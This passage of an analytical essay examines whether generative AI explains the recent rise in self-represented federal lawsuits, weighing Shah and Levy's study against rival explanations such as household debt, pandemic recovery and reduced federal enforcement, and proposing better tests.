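They also ran regressions that adjusted for the type of case and the court, and found that the odds of a case having a pro se party rose by at most 0.8% a year. At that pace, the share would have grown from 11.6% in FY2022 to about 11.9% by FY2025, but it reached 16.8%. Shah and Levy therefore have a good argument that a slow long-term trend doesn't explain the rise.

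It works less well against a temporary swing. Georgetown Law gives the example of a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when the number of pro se filings grew by 42%. Someone comparing filings before and after Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 would have found a striking rise. U.S. Courts' C-13 tables show that the share then fell from 12.0% in FY2012 to 10.3% in FY2014.

The recent rise in the IDB series is faster, at 5.8 points in three years, or about 1.9 points a year, compared with about one point a year from 2008 to 2012. It has also taken the share well above the earlier high. But the figures cover only three years after ChatGPT's release, too few to show whether this rise will also reverse.

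Shah and Levy say the rise has no precedent in 25 years of records. The series cannot go back much further because courts began recording self-representation systematically only in October 1995. A Federal Judicial Center study that Gough and Taylor Poppe summarize found that the pro se rate in ten busy districts rose from 15% to 24% between FY1991 and FY1994. That rate may include prisoners and covers only ten districts, but it suggests that large, fast increases were possible before AI.

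### Local peaks

Pro se filings also swing more in individual districts than in the national averages. Shah and Levy list the year in which each of 90 district courts had its most pro se filings between FY2008 and FY2022. Of these courts, 37 peaked between 2010 and 2013, compared with about 24 if the peaks were spread evenly over the fifteen years. Northern Illinois, Northern Georgia and Northern California peaked in 2012, while New Jersey and Southern New York peaked in 2015. The most common peak year was 2018, with 15 districts.

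The peaks partly cancel out in the national total because they came in different years. If one court had 100 pro se cases in 2012 and 60 in 2018, and another had 60 in 2012 and 100 in 2018, their combined total would be 160 in both years, even though each court's count changed a lot.

Shah and Levy compare each district's FY2025 filings with its own previous peak, a stricter test than comparing them with an average. Filings were above the peak in 75 of the 90 districts, equal to it in one and below it in 14. The median district was about 33% above its previous peak. The rise is therefore widespread by local standards too, though ten of the 75 districts exceeded their previous peak by less than 10%.

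These district figures seem to cover a narrower set of cases than the national counts. They imply about 1,550 pro se filings in Northern Georgia in FY2025, while the C-13 table from U.S. Courts lists 2,001. The comparison with earlier peaks still holds if Shah and Levy used the same definition throughout.

### What a formal test could add

Shah and Levy call their charts "visual tests" and invite readers to judge how unusual the break is. They don't report a statistical test for a break in the filing series. Cohen-Sasson ran one on similar data and found no significant jump at ChatGPT's release, but a much steeper rise afterward.

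That test fixes the date of the break in advance. Another kind estimates the date from the data. It fits one line before and another after each possible month, then picks the month that gives the smallest errors. Yearly totals are too coarse for this, but the IDB has the filing date of every case, and Shah and Levy already use it to chart case durations by month. A best-fitting month in 2021 would support Georgetown Law's dating, while one in 2023 or 2024 would support Shah and Levy's.

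## Does the evidence show that AI caused the rise in self-represented lawsuits?

AI probably contributed to the rise, but nobody has shown how much of it would have happened anyway. Shah and Levy call their paper "necessarily descriptive" and say they don't claim to identify a causal effect. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at once, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group of people without it.

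The two researchers don't always keep to this limit. In the introduction they say only that the filing figures are "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role", but in the conclusion they call the rise "technology-driven". Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research and support organization, told Law360 that nobody has been able to say whether AI is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court".

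Shah and Levy point to the kinds of cases that grew and how widely the growth spread across the country, rather than using a comparison group.

### Simple and complex cases

If AI helps mainly with writing, self-representation should grow most in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work. A civil rights or consumer credit case often ends at or soon after the complaint stage. A patent case can require expert witnesses and a long exchange of evidence, work that a chatbot can't easily take over.

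To test this, Shah and Levy calculated the pro se share of cases under each of 86 Nature of Suit codes from FY2015 to FY2022. They split the codes at the case-weighted median, so each group contains about half of all cases rather than half of the codes. They labeled the 48 codes with a pro se share of 9.2% or more "simple" and the 38 with 9.0% or less "complex".

The researchers acknowledge that their "simple" and "complex" labels reflect how often litigants used to represent themselves in each type of case, not how hard the law is. Antitrust suits (9.6% self-represented) and racketeering suits (30.5%) count as simple, while car accident suits (3.2%) and unpaid wage suits (5.6%) count as complex.

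Shah and Levy report that the pro se share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. They also found that 63% of simple cases, but no complex ones, fall under codes for which the courts publish a complaint form for people without lawyers. This supports the idea that simple cases are easier to draft, but the complex figure is zero partly because the researchers did not count the code for wage claims. The courts publish a form for those claims too, and they make up about 8% of the complex group.

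#### Would other causes produce the same pattern?

In the researchers' economic model, AI lowers the value of a lawyer to a litigant (V) by an amount a, so people whose V was only slightly above the lawyer's price (p) now sue alone. In this invented example, a lawyer costs $8,000 and AI lowers V by $2,000:

| Value of a lawyer before AI | Civil rights litigants | Patent litigants |
| --- | --- | --- |
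| Below $8,000 (already sue alone) | 50 | 5 |
| $8,000 to just under $10,000 (sue alone once they have AI) | 10 | 2 |
| $10,000 or more (still hire a lawyer) | 40 | 93 |

The pro se share rises from 50% to 60% in civil rights and from 5% to 7% in patents, much like the pattern in the paper. But the increase depends entirely on the middle row, which we can't infer from the pro se share before AI because that share reflects only the top row. If 12 patent litigants were in the middle row instead of two, the patent share would rise to 17%, a larger increase than in civil rights. Shah and Levy approximate the increase as a × f(p), where f(p) measures how many litigants are clustered around the lawyer's price. A type of case can have many people already suing alone but few close to switching.

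The model also gives the same result without AI. If lawyers raise their price from $8,000 to $10,000, the same ten civil rights litigants and two patent litigants drop their lawyers, and both shares rise by as much as before. A household that has lost income and can no longer afford $8,000 would similarly go without a lawyer. A larger rise in simple cases could therefore come from AI, more expensive lawyers or poorer clients.

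Higher legal fees should reduce the number of cases filed with lawyers. However, *The New Pro Se* reports that in civil rights, both pro se and represented filings rose after ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence that the rise in pro se filings did not come simply from people switching away from lawyers, whether because of fees or for another reason.

#### Percentage points or proportional growth?

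The contrast between the two groups also depends on how one measures growth. The earlier shares below come from adding up the codes listed in the paper. The FY2025 shares are rounded figures from an appendix chart that divides the codes slightly differently (51 and 35).

| Group | Pro se share, FY2015–FY2022 | Pro se share, FY2025 | Change in percentage points | FY2025 as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
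| Simple | 22.9% | 31% | about 8 | about 1.35 |
| Complex | 5.3% | 7% | about 1.7 | about 1.3 |

The pro se share rose by nearly five times as many percentage points in the simple group as in the other group, but the two shares grew by similar proportions. A cause that raised the pro se share of every kind of case by a third would produce shares of 30.5% and 7.1%, close to the actual shares. Shah and Levy repeated the split at several other percentiles and found the same separation. These checks don't address this problem because they still sort cases by their earlier pro se share.

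Narrower categories are more informative. Cohen-Sasson compared the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff before and after ChatGPT's release:

| Type of case | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Other statutory | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | +7.4 |
| Real property | +7.2 |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.2 |
| Tax | +4.7 |
| Contract | +3.3 |
| Forfeiture and penalty | +1.1 |
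| Labor | +0.6 |
| Intellectual property | +0.1 |
| Social Security | −2.3 |
| Immigration | −3.7 |

In these results, the pro se share did not rise by the same proportion in every type of case, so whatever caused the rise affected some types more than others. Based on the codes in Shah and Levy's list, about 5% of labor and intellectual property cases were pro se before AI. If those shares had grown by half, the average increase for all cases in Cohen-Sasson's data, each would have risen by about 2.5 percentage points. The share for "other statutory" cases started at 11.2%, compared with 28.2% for civil rights cases, but rose more.

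The AI explanation predicts the flat result for intellectual property. The labor result is harder to explain, because it seems a chatbot could help with a wage claim.

The declines also conflict with Shah and Levy's statement, in their conclusion, that the largest pro se increases were in civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals. They themselves put Social Security appeals and most immigration suits in the complex group, where they report almost no rise.

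### Almost every state

Shah and Levy compared each state's pro se filings in FY2025 with its highest annual total from FY2005 to FY2022. All but six states exceeded that peak, as did most of the 94 districts. A new legal clinic or a rule change in one court couldn't have caused such a broad rise.

The main alternatives to AI are also national causes, and they could have produced the same geographic pattern. Changes in household debt or federal policy reach every state too, and the cluster of district peaks after the Great Recession is a precedent. The geographic pattern is good evidence against local explanations, but it doesn't show that AI is a more likely cause than the economy.

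### What happened in Vermont

The District of Vermont is the paper's most concrete example of AI leading people to file lawsuits. Its pro se cases rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to 1,121 in FY2024. Nearly all of the added cases were petitions for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. The petitioners had applied to USCIS for green cards or other immigration benefits and wanted a judge to order the agency to decide. Some had applied two or more years earlier.

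Long delays had already produced a wave of immigration mandamus suits before ChatGPT was released. TRAC counted 1,295 nationwide in FY2020 and 5,284 in FY2022. Lawyers probably filed most of them, since only about 6% of cases under the relevant suit code were pro se. AI may be the reason so many applicants in Vermont sued without a lawyer, but it can't explain why applicants were suing.

Even that is uncertain, because the applicants also had each other's online instructions on where to file and whom to name as defendants. Applicants could have copied a shared petition without using AI. The one guide that Shah and Levy reproduce dates from December 2024, over two months after FY2024 ended, so it can't have caused that year's peak, though they present it as representative of earlier guides. They don't report testing any Vermont petitions for AI text.

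Vermont accounted for about 12% of the national increase in pro se filings from FY2022 to FY2024, and 5% of the increase from FY2022 to FY2025. Removing Vermont lowers the national pro se share in the IDB for FY2024 from 17.1% to 16.6%, so the overall trend doesn't depend on it.

The Vermont petitions matter more to the split between simple and complex cases. Their suit code is in the complex group, so the best-documented surge of AI-assisted filing happened in the group where AI was expected to make little difference. By a rough calculation, Vermont accounts for between a third and a half of the growth in complex pro se cases. Without Vermont, the complex share in FY2025 would be about 6% instead of 7%, only about 1.15 times its earlier level. The remaining complex cases still grew more slowly than the simple ones, as Shah and Levy argue.

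### Three rival explanations

In its critique, Georgetown Law argues that the rise is at least as consistent with economic hardship as with AI. It also cites the recovery from the pandemic and reduced federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law as possible explanations.

#### Household debt

Georgetown Law reports that total household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, including $1.28 trillion on credit cards, and that more lower-income borrowers were falling behind. These totals don't show that hardship increased at the right time or by enough to explain the rise in self-represented lawsuits.

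Its example of someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill also fits state courts better than federal ones. That person would be a defendant, while the federal increase is among plaintiffs.

The critique's stronger argument is that hardship, like AI, would raise self-representation mostly in Shah and Levy's simple group because of who brings each kind of case. According to Georgetown Law, the average patent holder earns $256,000, and people in foreclosure or consumer cases are likely to have much less.

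The best reply comes from fee waivers, which courts grant to people who declare that they can't afford the filing fee. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of pro se cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after. If those rates apply to all the pro se plaintiffs in the study, the quarterly averages work out as follows:

| Pro se filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
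| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a fee waiver | about 1,760 | about 2,310 | +31% |
| Without one | about 2,400 | about 4,120 | +72% |
| All | 4,152 | 6,423 | +55% |

About three quarters of the additional filings came from people without a fee waiver, so the poorest litigants don't account for most of the rise. That leaves people who can pay the $405 filing fee but not a lawyer, and people who can't find a lawyer at any price. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. AI plausibly made these lawsuits possible, but nobody knows how common such cases are.

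Georgetown Law also cites the 42% rise in pro se filings around the Great Recession. Law360, using official data, gives a much smaller increase of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The periods differ, and Law360 doesn't say whether its count includes prisoners. Hardship can clearly raise pro se filings, but even going by the 42% figure, it would have had to raise them much faster this time to explain the recent rise.

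Researchers also disagree about the economy's role in state courts. Tashea cites rising consumer debt and defaults as a possible cause of pro se suits. Contract disputes drove an increase in state civil cases from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. His colleague Diane Robinson said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that nothing in the economy explained the growth in contract cases. She suggested that generative AI might, though court administrators don't know. Debt collectors file many of those cases, and they could be using AI too.

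#### Recovery from the pandemic

Some of the rise is a return to normal after the pandemic. Returning to the FY2019 level accounts for 3,388 of the 19,168 pro se filings added between FY2022 and FY2025, or 18%. A backlog of postponed suits could add to that, but the backlog should shrink with time, whereas the increase was largest in FY2025.

#### The retreat of federal enforcement

Georgetown Law argues that people have to sue for themselves when agencies stop suing on their behalf. It says that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its attorneys.

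The critique is correct that the largest yearly increase came in FY2025, when pro se filings rose by 10,012. But filings had already risen by 9,156 between FY2022 and FY2024, before the new administration took office in January 2025. Its policy changes can't explain that earlier increase, and they began more than three months into FY2025.

Cutbacks in agency enforcement could explain part of the second half of the rise. Georgetown Law quotes a federal court staff attorney in Minnesota who saw filings from non-prisoners jump by 50% from around March 2025. A jump of that size is plausible, since Shah and Levy's district figures put Minnesota's pro se filings in FY2025 at 46% above their previous peak. The timing doesn't show whether reduced enforcement or AI caused the jump, because AI was also improving and spreading in 2025. A better test would be whether self-represented plaintiffs began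 suing the same companies that agencies had stopped pursuing.

If Shah and Levy update the study without removing immigration detainees' petitions from their list of simple cases, they could attribute an effect of immigration enforcement to AI. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge expects Colorado's civil caseload to double in 2026 because of immigration habeas petitions as well as AI-assisted pro se suits.

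### Do the sizes match?

If AI brought many new plaintiffs to court, AI text should be about as common as the additional cases. The table counts as additional any pro se filings above the long-run average of 23,210 a year. The filing figures cover fiscal years, while the detector results cover calendar years.

| Year | Additional pro se cases, as a share of all filings | Complaints that Pangram flagged |
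| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 7.4% | 10.5% |

The sizes are similar, which is modest support for AI. If Pangram had flagged only 1% of complaints in 2025, it would be hard to argue that AI drafting explained most of the additional cases. But similar totals don't show that the flagged complaints and the additional cases are the same ones. These two invented courts would produce identical statistics:

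| | Court A | Court B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filings before AI | 1,000, including 110 pro se | 1,000, including 110 pro se |
| Filings after AI | 1,080, including 190 pro se | 1,080, including 190 pro se |
| Flagged among the 80 additional complaints | 80 | 0 |
| Flagged among the other 1,000 complaints | 0 | 80 |
| Additional pro se cases, as a share of filings | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Flagged share | 7.4% | 7.4% |

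In Court B, something else brought in the new plaintiffs, while lawyers and people who would have sued anyway started using AI. Court A doesn't prove that AI caused the rise either. Someone who sues because they lost their job may use a chatbot simply because it is available. AI can also lead to a lawsuit without leaving any text in the complaint, for example by telling someone that they have a legal claim. Shah and Levy mention this possibility but don't measure it.

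The match is weaker in data on self-represented plaintiffs alone. In *The New Pro Se*, about 35% of these plaintiffs' filings after ChatGPT's release were additional, but the share of complaints with an AI-like style rose by only 9.8 percentage points. AI-drafted complaints could account for all the additional filings only if the style score missed roughly two thirds of them. That is possible, since the score's miss rate is unknown. The comparison is also rough because the score covers only two categories of cases.

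### What data would link AI to the additional cases?

A useful first step would be to count the pro se complaints that contain no AI text. If AI is bringing in new plaintiffs and nothing else has changed, that count should stay near its old level, as in Court A, where it remains at 110. If AI is only changing how the same people write, the count should fall. A large rise would be evidence of another cause. Making this count requires separate detector results for pro se and represented complaints and a measured miss rate, because complaints with undetected AI text would be counted as having none.

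Researchers could also check whether self-representation grew more in places where people use AI more. The published figures allow a crude version for seven of the federal circuits, which are regional groups of districts. The flag rates come from Cohen-Sasson's style score for free-form complaints. The growth figures compare Shah and Levy's district counts for FY2025 with the sum of each district's earlier peak:

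| Circuit | Pro se complaints flagged | Pro se filings in FY2025, compared with earlier peaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenth | 33.3% | +35% |
| Fourth | 30.0% | +32% |
| First | 29.3% | +55% |
| D.C. | 29.1% | +112% |
| Eleventh | 24.7% | +48% |
| Sixth | 15.5% | +35% |
| Ninth | 14.9% | +18% |

Across circuits, the flag rate is only weakly related to growth in self-represented lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit is lowest on both measures, but the Tenth has twice the Sixth's flag rate and the same growth. Seven circuits are too few for a firm conclusion, and the flag rates include complaints that would have scored highly before ChatGPT. Usage records from AI companies, broken down by district and month, would allow a much better test, especially if researchers also adjusted for local unemployment and debt.

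An experiment could directly measure how AI affects the number of people who sue. A legal-aid group could offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of the people who ask about bringing a federal claim, then count how many in each half file. If 30 of every 100 people with the tool sued, compared with 20 of every 100 without it, the tool would have added ten lawsuits per 100 people. The people without it could still use ChatGPT on their own, so the result would probably understate the effect of AI. Cohen-Sasson suggests surveys and interviews with litigants. These could be cheaper, and researchers could ask litigants whether they would have sued without a chatbot.
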